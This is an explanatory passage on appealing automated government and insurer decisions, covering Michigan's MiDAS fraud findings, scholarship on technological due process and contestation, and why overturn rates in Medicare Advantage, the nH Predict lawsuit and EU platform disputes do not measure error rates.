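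By August 2015 the system had produced more than 50,000 potential fraud cases. Michigan Public's *State settles lawsuit over false unemployment fraud claims* (2017) reports that an initial state review found a 93% error rate. InsuranceNewsNet links that rate to fraud findings that no human had reviewed, so the rate may not apply to all 50,000 cases. A report reposted by the AI Incident Database puts the number of people the agency accused through the software at about 40,000.

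A mismatch between two records can come from an honest mistake or an employer's error, while fraud requires intent. In *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019), a federal appeals court described how former claimants said the agency had gone from a mismatch to a finding of fraud. They said its system sent them a questionnaire, often to an online account they had stopped using when their benefits ended, and recorded fraud by default if they did not answer within ten days.

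The state auditor found that in 2014 the agency had not properly notified the people it accused, so they could not appeal in time (Open Minds, *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud*, 2017). When people did appeal, the fraud finding was upheld in only 8% of cases. But many first learned of the accusation when the state took their money. According to Bridge Michigan, the state later acknowledged that nobody had double-checked the computer's conclusions and that it had added large penalties automatically.

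As in Australia, it took lawsuits to make the agency look for other people affected, which individual appeals had not done. The United Auto Workers, a trade union, and several accused people sued in federal court in 2015, and that August the agency stopped relying on the software alone to decide cases. A 2017 settlement required the agency to review every computer-generated fraud case, notify people properly and give them a chance to respond, according to Bridge Michigan. State law now also forbids fraud findings based only on a discrepancy identified by a computer, and requires an employee to examine the facts and decide independently.

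Compensation took longer and reached fewer people. The state fought a separate class action until the Michigan Supreme Court ruled in 2022 that the victims could claim money, according to Michigan Public (2022). The Michigan Attorney General (2022) then announced a $20 million settlement, which a judge approved in January 2024. The settlement covered only people from whom the state first took money on or after 9 March 2015, because such claims had to be filed within six months and the lawsuit was filed that September. This cutoff excluded some people who had missed their appeal because of poor notice. The parties listed about 8,100 people, though *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency’s Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024) puts the class at approximately 3,000.

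### Citron's technological due process

In *Technological Due Process* (2008), published five years before Michigan switched on MiDAS, the law professor Danielle Citron explained why ordinary procedure copes badly with such systems. American law requires an agency to give a person notice and a hearing when it decides their case, and to consult the public when it makes a general rule. A programmer who turns a benefits policy into code may change the policy without either protection, and the code then decides thousands of cases. In Colorado, programmers had built more than 900 incorrect rules into the state's benefits system.

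Citron proposes that systems keep an audit trail of the facts and rules behind each decision, so that the agency can give proper notice. Officials who hear appeals should learn about automation bias and explain in detail how far they relied on the computer. Agencies should also test their systems, open the code to outside scrutiny and avoid automating decisions that call for discretion.

Citron also wants courts to count the errors prevented in other people's cases when they decide whether extra procedure is worth its cost. American courts weigh that cost partly against the errors the procedure is likely to prevent. An expert who examines the software may cost far more than one person's benefit is worth, but if the expert finds a fault, the agency can correct every case it affects. For the benefits office, a £2,000 investigation would be expensive for the cook's claim alone but would cost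 £40 a claim if it led the office to correct all 50.

Robodebt shows a weakness in this argument. Carney found and explained the fault in a hearing that cost little, but the department did not correct the other cases. The wider gain from an appeal depends on a duty to apply its finding to everyone else affected.

### Kaminski and Urban's types of contestation

In *The Right to Contest AI* (2021), Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban ask what form a right to contest should take, and classify existing procedures by two features. The first is whether the law sets detailed rules for the process or only a general standard. The second is whether it provides only a process or also a substantive right that sets out the grounds on which a person should win.

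| | Process only | Process and a substantive right |
|---|---|---|
| General standard | The GDPR's right to contest automated decisions | The EU right to have personal data erased, including from search results |
| Detailed rules | US procedure for removing and restoring allegedly infringing material online | US procedure for disputing credit card bills |

The credit card procedure shows how much detailed rules can help someone without a lawyer. A cardholder has 60 days to dispute a charge. The lender must acknowledge the dispute within 30 days and settle it within two billing cycles, and may not try to collect the disputed amount in the meantime. Under the GDPR's standard, the organisation designs most of the appeal itself. This flexibility suits decisions as different as a loan and a dismissal, but it also means a company can set up a weak procedure and keep using it until someone challenges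 it.

In Michigan, detailed rules on notice and deadlines would have helped most. Robodebt's targets already had an appeal process, and the law supported them because it required the department to use fortnightly income. They lacked a way to make the department obey that law in cases the tribunal had not heard.

### Huq's case for a better machine instead of a human

Aziz Huq doubts that people need a right to a human decision. In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), he examines four possible justifications: accuracy across the population, the person's interest in taking part and hearing reasons, the need for individual treatment, and harm to others. He finds that none supports a general right, largely because humans, too, often make mistakes, generalise from past cases and give reasons that may not be the real ones. Huq instead proposes a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision" that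 courts could enforce. Roughly, this means a decision by a system that its operator has tested and corrected for error and discrimination.

The benefits office wrongly refuses 2,000 people each year. If 200 of them appealed and all won, the other 1,800 would still be without money. If the office instead improved its software so that 8% of refusals were wrong rather than 10%, it would spare about 400 people a wrong refusal, including those who would never have appealed.

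One reply is that calibration is measured across groups, so it doesn't show that each person received the justice they are owed. Reuben Binns argues in *Human Judgment in Algorithmic Loops* (2022) that individual justice means assessing a case on its own merits, which can require human judgement. A perfectly calibrated system could still refuse the cook, whose payslips it cannot read. Huq can answer that the office should let the software read payslips, but no design will cover every circumstance, and an appeal lets the person raise what was left out.

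Another reply rests on dignity. Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson argue in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (2019) that people who judge others should be open to being judged in the same way, which a machine cannot be. This argument has some force for criminal sentencing, but it is less convincing for a benefits office where a reviewer on a permanent salary spends two minutes on each file, since the claimant gets little respect from such a review either.

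The most practical objection is about accountability. The cook can see that a wage is wrong but can't tell whether the software is well calibrated, and so depends on the office to find out and act. Robodebt's operators had evidence in 2014 that averaging gave the wrong amount, but went ahead anyway. The tribunal cases at least put the fault on record, so that Carney and later the Royal Commission could use it.

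Still, both scandals partly support Huq, because lawsuits against the whole system achieved far more than correcting one debt at a time. Better calibration also helps people who never appeal, while appeals bring in facts that the software's testers didn't know to look for. An office that offered only one of these two rights would leave many errors in place.

### Do people find human review fairer?

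People generally say they prefer a human, but experiments suggest they want some other things more. Benjamin Chen, Alexander Stremitzer and Kevin Tobia tested this for court cases in *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (2022). Participants rated proceedings before a human judge as fairer than the same proceedings before an AI judge. The gap shrank when the AI judge held a hearing and gave a decision people could interpret. The gap also seemed to come more from doubts about the AI's accuracy and thoroughness than from a belief that the litigant had no chance to speak.

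Mireia Yurrita and colleagues tested human oversight and the right to contest separately in *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2023). They showed 267 people versions of a loan decision that differed in whether the applicant got an explanation, whether a human oversaw the decision and whether the applicant could contest it. Explanations made people feel better informed and the chance to contest made the procedure seem fairer, but human oversight had no detectable effect.

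These participants were judging imagined cases, and someone who has just lost their rent money may feel differently. Perceived fairness is also a poor guide to accuracy, because people could be satisfied with a polite reviewer who misses 70% of errors. But the results suggest that the benefits office would gain little trust by telling the cook that a person had glanced at the refusal, and more by explaining the refusal and offering a way to challenge it. Participants in Yurrita's study also disagreed about what they wanted from that challenge. They wanted the lender to consider personal circumstances, but also to decide quickly and treat everyone the same.

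## What appeal figures reveal and what they miss

Appeals correct individual decisions and also produce statistics, including the overturn rate, which is the share of appealed decisions that reviewers change. This rate covers only the decisions that somebody chose to appeal, so it doesn't measure how often a system errs overall, though journalists and campaigners often read it that way.

### Why an overturn rate is not an error rate

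Suppose the benefits office wrongly refuses 2,000 people in a year and rightly refuses 18,000. Appeals come from 300 of those wrongly refused and 900 of those rightly refused. Appellants can send in payslips, so reviewers catch far more errors than they do with the file alone. They overturn 240 of the 300 wrongful refusals, but also 45 of the 900 correct ones.

| Refusals | Total | Appealed | Overturned | Left in place |
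|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 2,000 | 300 | 240 | 1,760 |
| Right | 18,000 | 900 | 45 | 17,955 |
| All | 20,000 | 1,200 | 285 | 19,715 |

The overturn rate is 285 out of 1,200 appeals, or about 24%, although only 10% of refusals are wrong. The overturn rate is higher because people with a good case are more likely to appeal. Here 15% of the wrongly refused appeal, compared with 5% of the rightly refused.

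Appeals can also leave most errors uncorrected even when the overturn rate is high. Here they correct only 12% of the wrongful refusals (240 of 2,000). Another 60 people appeal and lose, and 1,700 never appeal. The appeal figures omit the 1,600 wrongful approvals, and reviewers add 45 more by overturning correct refusals.

Let *e* be the error rate among refusals, *a* the share of wrongly refused people who appeal, and *b* the share of rightly refused people who do. As before, *d* is the share of errors that reviewers correct and *f* the share of correct decisions that they wrongly override. Then

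overturn rate = (a × d × e + b × f × (1 − e)) / (a × e + b × (1 − e))

The office can count its appeals and overturned decisions but cannot directly observe any of the five quantities on the right. Very different situations can therefore produce the same overturn rate. For example, the office might introduce a simpler appeal form, so that 30% of the people wrongly refused and 20% of those rightly refused now appeal. Or it might keep the old form but improve its software, which then approves 1,000 of the people it used to refuse wrongly.

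| | Now | Simpler form | Better software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongful refusals | 2,000 | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| Appeals | 1,200 | 4,200 | 1,050 |
| Decisions overturned | 285 | 660 | 165 |
| Overturn rate | 24% | 16% | 16% |
| Wrongful refusals corrected | 240 | 480 | 120 |
| Wrongful refusals left in place | 1,760 | 1,520 | 880 |

The simpler form and the better software both help claimants, and both lower the overturn rate to 16%. The rate would also fall if the office told its reviewers to be stricter with appellants, but that would not help anyone who had been wrongly refused. The office could tell the first two changes apart by checking a random sample of the refusals that nobody appealed, since about 9% of these would be wrong with the simpler form and about 5% with the better software.

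### Four million denials in Medicare Advantage

Some of the most detailed appeal figures come from Medicare Advantage, the private version of Medicare. Its insurers often require prior authorisation, meaning they must agree to pay for a treatment before the patient gets it. They report their decisions to the government, and KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) gives the totals.

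| 2024 | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Requests decided | 52.8 million | |
| Denied in full or in part | 4.1 million | 7.7% of requests |
| Denials appealed | About 470,000 | 11.5% of denials |
| Denials overturned in full or in part | About 380,000 | 80.7% of appeals |
| Denials not appealed | About 3.6 million | 88.5% of denials |

These figures are consistent with almost any error rate. If the overturned denials were the only errors, about 9% of all denials were wrong. If every denial that nobody appealed was wrong as well, about 98% were. The true rate is presumably somewhere between the two.

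A denial can be overturned even when the insurer's reviewer made no mistake. KFF notes that the first request may have lacked the documents needed to justify the treatment. Such a denial is still an error by the definition used here if a fully informed person would have approved the request, but the remedy would be to get better information from doctors rather than to replace the software or retrain the staff.

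Appeal and overturn rates vary widely among insurers. Patients or their doctors appealed 1.6% of denials at Kaiser, which generally runs its own hospitals, and 19.9% at CVS. Kaiser overturned 51.0% of the denials that people appealed, while Centene overturned 95.5%. Neither rate can be reliably inferred from the other. Kaiser had the lowest of both, but in traditional Medicare, the part run by the government, a lower appeal rate went with a higher overturn rate. In 2022 people appealed 1.5% of its denials for medical equipment and won 63.9% of those appeals, while they appealed 19.6% of its denials for ambulance transport and won 26.3%. This Medicare pattern would be expected if people appeal only the strongest cases when appeals are rare.

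KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) analyses 2025 data from only the largest insurers. They denied 12% of standard, non-urgent requests in Medicare Advantage and overturned 67% of the denials that people appealed. The 67% is not directly comparable with the earlier overturn rate of 80.7%, because it covers six insurers, leaves out urgent requests, and was weighted by each insurer's enrolment instead of its number of appeals. The insurers also did not have to publish how many appeals they received, so one that reports overturning 0% may have rejected every appeal or received none.

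The largest insurers in two other markets overturned a smaller share of appealed denials than Medicare Advantage insurers did, at 47% in Medicaid managed care and 43% in the federal marketplace for individual insurance. Good oversight can raise the overturn rate, so the higher rate in Medicare Advantage doesn't necessarily mean that its insurers make more mistakes. When they reject an appeal, the case automatically goes to an independent reviewer, which does not happen in the other two markets. The health department's inspector general has suggested that this gives Medicare Advantage insurers a reason to review appeals more carefully themselves.

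### Nursing care after a hospital stay

The HHS Office of Inspector General's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* covers requests to 19 insurers in June 2024 for admission to skilled nursing facilities, where patients recover after an illness, injury or operation. The insurers denied 12% of these requests. Patients and their providers appealed 18% of the denials, and the insurers overturned 95% of the denials that were appealed. Out of every 1,000 requests, 120 were denied, and about 22 of those denials were appealed while about 98 were not.

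The inspector general argues that a 95% overturn rate raises concerns about the denials that were not appealed. This is reasonable, but it doesn't follow that 95% of those denials would also have been overturned. At the benefits office, a quarter of the refusals that people appeal are wrong, compared with 9% of the rest. In nursing care, too, appealed denials may be wrong more often than the rest, because families and hospitals probably put most effort into the clearest cases.

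An overturn rate close to 100% is hard to interpret because an insurer can choose to reverse any denial that is appealed. UnitedHealth overturned 99.7% of its appealed nursing-facility denials, according to Becker's Payer Issues' *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials*. Either almost all these denials were wrong, or the company approves nearly every patient who appeals, whatever the merits. In the second case, whether patients get care depends partly on whether they appeal.

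The figures were much lower for other kinds of care. HHS Office of Inspector General's *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care* reports that insurers overturned 36% of appealed denials for long-term care hospitals and 43% for inpatient rehabilitation. For rehabilitation, the rate ranged from 14% at one insurer to 86% at another. The insurers' association AHIP objected that both reports ignored well-documented concerns about wide variations in the cost and quality of such care (Becker's Payer Issues' *Health plans challenge OIG's MA post-acute findings*). Those concerns are an argument for having insurers check requests, but they don't explain why insurers so often reverse their own denials.

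### Which denials involve software

None of these statistics record whether software contributed to a denial. The government's data combine all the services covered by an insurer's contract. The inspector general wants data on each request, including the type of service and the contractor that handled it, but those data would not show whether or how an algorithm affected the decision.

Much of the public argument is about nH Predict, a tool owned by naviHealth, a UnitedHealth subsidiary that also works for other insurers. The tool compares a patient with a database of about six million earlier patients and estimates, among other things, how long the patient will need to stay in a nursing facility.

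UnitedHealth Group gives its own account in a court filing, *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026). About 2,000 care coordinators, such as nurses and physical therapists, review requests and current stays. They may approve coverage but not deny it, a limit that can also be placed on software. Doubtful cases go to one of about 122 physicians, who make every denial and, according to the company, do so without relying on nH Predict. The company says coordinators use the tool to help plan a patient's discharge and schedule reviews of whether the stay is still necessary. It also says that they have not used the tool for prior authorisation since May 2023 and that naviHealth does not use it for rehabilitation facilities or long-term care hospitals.

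In the inspector general's study, insurers overturned 97% of naviHealth's nursing-facility denials that patients appealed, but this widely quoted figure may not reflect errors by the nH Predict tool. The study covered admissions in June 2024, a year after the company says it stopped using nH Predict for them. LeadingAge's *New OIG Findings Underscore Barriers to SNF Care in Medicare Advantage*, from an association of care providers, asserts that naviHealth does use an algorithm for prior authorisation, so the point is in dispute. NaviHealth handled half of the nursing-facility requests in the study and denied 14% of them. It also denied 68% of requests for inpatient rehabilitation and 73% of those for long-term care hospitals. If it does not use nH Predict for those requests, as it says, people can produce very high denial rates without that tool.

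The company's account leaves open whether the tool influences decisions about stays already under way. Coverage may end at each review date, so a tool that helps set those dates affects who is considered for denial and when. HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, by a critic of the industry, reports that internal documents set a 2023 target of keeping stays within 1% of the length the tool projected, and that staff who missed it risked discipline. If so, the tool may in practice have determined some decisions, even though a physician signed each one.

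A Senate investigation found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for post-acute care (care after a hospital stay) rose from 8.7% in 2019 to 22.7% in 2022, according to an article reproduced by the North Dakota Legislature (2025). The rise coincided with the use of naviHealth's software, nH Predict. But naviHealth began managing this care for UnitedHealth's plans in July 2019, bringing in its staff and procedures at the same time as the software, so the timing doesn't show how much of the rise, if any, was due to the software.

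### The lawsuit over nH Predict

The dispute reached a federal court in Minnesota in November 2023. The lead plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old who broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealth stopped paying for his rehabilitation after about 19 days, and his family paid for nearly a year of care until he died. In their *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024), the plaintiffs allege that the company used nH Predict in place of medical professionals even though it knew the tool had a "90% error rate".

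That figure is an overturn rate, meaning that about 90% of the denials that patients challenged were eventually reversed. The plaintiffs also allege that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal. At these rates, 100,000 denials would lead to 200 appeals and 180 reversals. The two rates don't show how many of the other 99,800 denials were wrong, so the overall error rate could be 90% or far below 1%. The alleged appeal rate is much lower than the 18% that the inspector general found for nursing-facility admissions, although the lawsuit is mainly about stays that the insurer cut short.

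The two figures together give the plaintiffs a better argument. If a company knows that few people appeal its denials and that it reverses most of the ones they do appeal, it has little reason to prevent wrongful denials, because it saves money on every one that goes unappealed.

In February 2025 the court dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. But it let the plaintiffs continue with the claim that UnitedHealth broke its contracts, which promised that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that the court also excused the plaintiffs from the usual legal requirement to complete Medicare's appeal process before suing.

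On 9 March 2026, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota ordered UnitedHealth to disclose how nH Predict works, what it was meant to achieve and whether its developers designed it to replace physicians' decisions (*Order*, 2026). The company must also hand over its internal AI review board's documents on the tool, but not the source code. The judge deferred the central question of whether nH Predict made coverage decisions.

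UnitedHealth Group denied the allegations again in September in its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026). At that point the court had not certified a class, so the case did not yet cover other patients. The plaintiffs have until 31 December 2026 to ask for certification, and the case should be ready for trial around 6 December 2027, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026). Those dates may slip, because in September the court extended one deadline and asked both sides to propose new dates for others (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, 2026).

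### Appeals against online platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act gives users of online platforms two ways to challenge a decision about content, such as the removal of a post or the suspension of an account. They have at least six months to complain to the platform, free of charge, and the platform may not decide the complaint by software alone. They can also take the dispute to an independent body that a national regulator has certified. Very small companies are largely exempt.

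The Act also lets people complain when a platform leaves up a post that they reported. Nobody appeals against a wrongful approval at the benefits office, but someone who reported a threat has a reason to object if it stays online. A platform's appeal figures can therefore include posts wrongly left up as well as posts wrongly removed. They still omit harmful posts that nobody reported.

According to the European Commission's count in early 2026, users had challenged about 165 million moderation decisions through the platforms' own complaint systems, and the platforms had reversed roughly 30% of them. The outside bodies handle far fewer cases. In the first half of 2025 they reviewed some 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed. The two percentages cover differently selected groups, because many people who go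 to an outside body have already lost a complaint to the platform and still think it worth continuing.

Default decisions make the outside bodies' figures harder to interpret. These bodies often cannot see a removed post unless the platform supplies it. If a platform does not provide the content, Appeals Centre Europe, a body certified in Ireland, decides for the user by default. It reported in 2025 that it had overturned platforms' decisions in more than three quarters of over 1,500 cases, but this total includes the defaults.

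Suppose a dispute body closes 100 cases. In 50, it sees the post and overturns the platform's decision 20 times. In the other 50, the platform sends nothing and the user wins by default. Counting defaults, the published overturn rate is 70%, but the body disagreed with the platform in only 40% of the cases it examined. The 40% is not an error rate either. If the platform tends to withhold posts when its decisions are hardest to defend, the examined cases will make its moderation look better than it is. A dispute body should therefore publish defaults separately, as a measure of how well the platform cooperates.

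An overturned decision may also change nothing for the user, because platforms must engage with the outside bodies in good faith but do not have to follow their decisions. Finding out how many people got a remedy would require counting restored posts and accounts.

### Who appeals and who does not

Appeal figures can mislead about which groups the software treats worst, because some wrongly refused people are more likely to appeal than others. Suppose that half of the benefits office's 2,000 wrongly refused claimants are used to dealing with officials and 25% of them appeal, while only 5% of the other half do. The first group then makes 250 appeals and the second makes 50. Judging by appeals alone, the software would seem to err five times as often against the first group, although it made 1,000 errors against each.

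After the office corrects 80% of the errors that people appeal, 800 remain in the first group and 960 in the second. The appeals process has made a neutral system unequal. If the developers use the appeals to decide which faults to fix, the confident first group will benefit again.

Evidence on people who apply for benefits suggests that such differences are real, although applying is not the same as appealing. In *Who Is Screened Out?* (2019), Manasi Deshpande and Yue Li studied what happened when the US Social Security Administration closed local offices, where staff help people claim disability benefits. In the surrounding areas, the number of people receiving these benefits fell by 16% while applications fell by only 10%, so the closures discouraged some people who would have been approved. The effects were largest for people with little education and for those with moderately severe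 conditions.

Appealing probably puts off more people than applying does. The claimant has just been told officially that they do not qualify, and has to argue with the reasons, often in a second language or while ill. In Medicare Advantage, a doctor or hospital, which also has an interest in the outcome, can appeal for the patient. This may be one reason why the share of denials appealed is as high as 11.5%. Nobody has a similar interest in the cook's case, except perhaps the landlord.

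### Simpler forms, personal help and automatic review

Randomised trials show that small changes can persuade more people to claim what they are owed. For *Psychological Frictions and the Incomplete Take-Up of Social Benefits* (2015), Saurabh Bhargava and Dayanand Manoli worked with the US tax authority to send new letters to 35,050 people who had not claimed a tax credit despite an earlier notice. Many claimed after just getting another letter. Simpler letters and a more prominent statement of the amount at stake raised the response further, but attempts to reduce the stigma of claiming did not. This suggests that the benefits office should keep its refusal letter short and state how much rent support the cook would get if the appeal succeeded.

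Helping people apply for a benefit can raise enrollment more than information alone. *Take-Up and Targeting* (Finkelstein and Notowidigdo, 2019) followed 30,000 older people who probably qualified for food assistance but did not receive it. Within nine months, 6% of those left alone had enrolled, as had 11% of those given information and 18% of those also offered help with the application. However, the people who enrolled after being contacted had higher incomes and were less sick than those who enrolled without prompting. Offering everyone help with appeals may likewise raise the number of appeals without reaching the people who need help most.

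Skilled help can also affect who wins. In the 1989 British study *The Effectiveness of Representation at Tribunals*, Hazel Genn and Yvette Genn estimated that having a skilled representative raised an appellant's chance of success at a social security tribunal from 30% to 48%. Representatives may choose stronger cases, which is hard to adjust for fully, but they also know which evidence a tribunal needs.

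Under automatic review, a decision is reviewed without anyone having to request it. Medicare Advantage uses this for the second stage of an appeal, so a case rejected at the first stage goes straight to an independent reviewer. The 88.5% of denials that are never appealed don't get this review.

The benefits office could review all 20,000 refusals without waiting for appeals. Working only from the file, its usual reviewers would correct 600 wrongful refusals, compared with the 240 that appeals correct now. But they would need to do 20,000 reviews instead of 1,200, and would correct three errors per 100 files instead of 20. Appellants bring payslips that the file lacks, so the office would also have to request payslips itself to match the 80% success rate of its appeals. It would take less work to ring the refused claimants who have not responded, starting with those who have little education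 or poor health, and ask whether the recorded wage is right.
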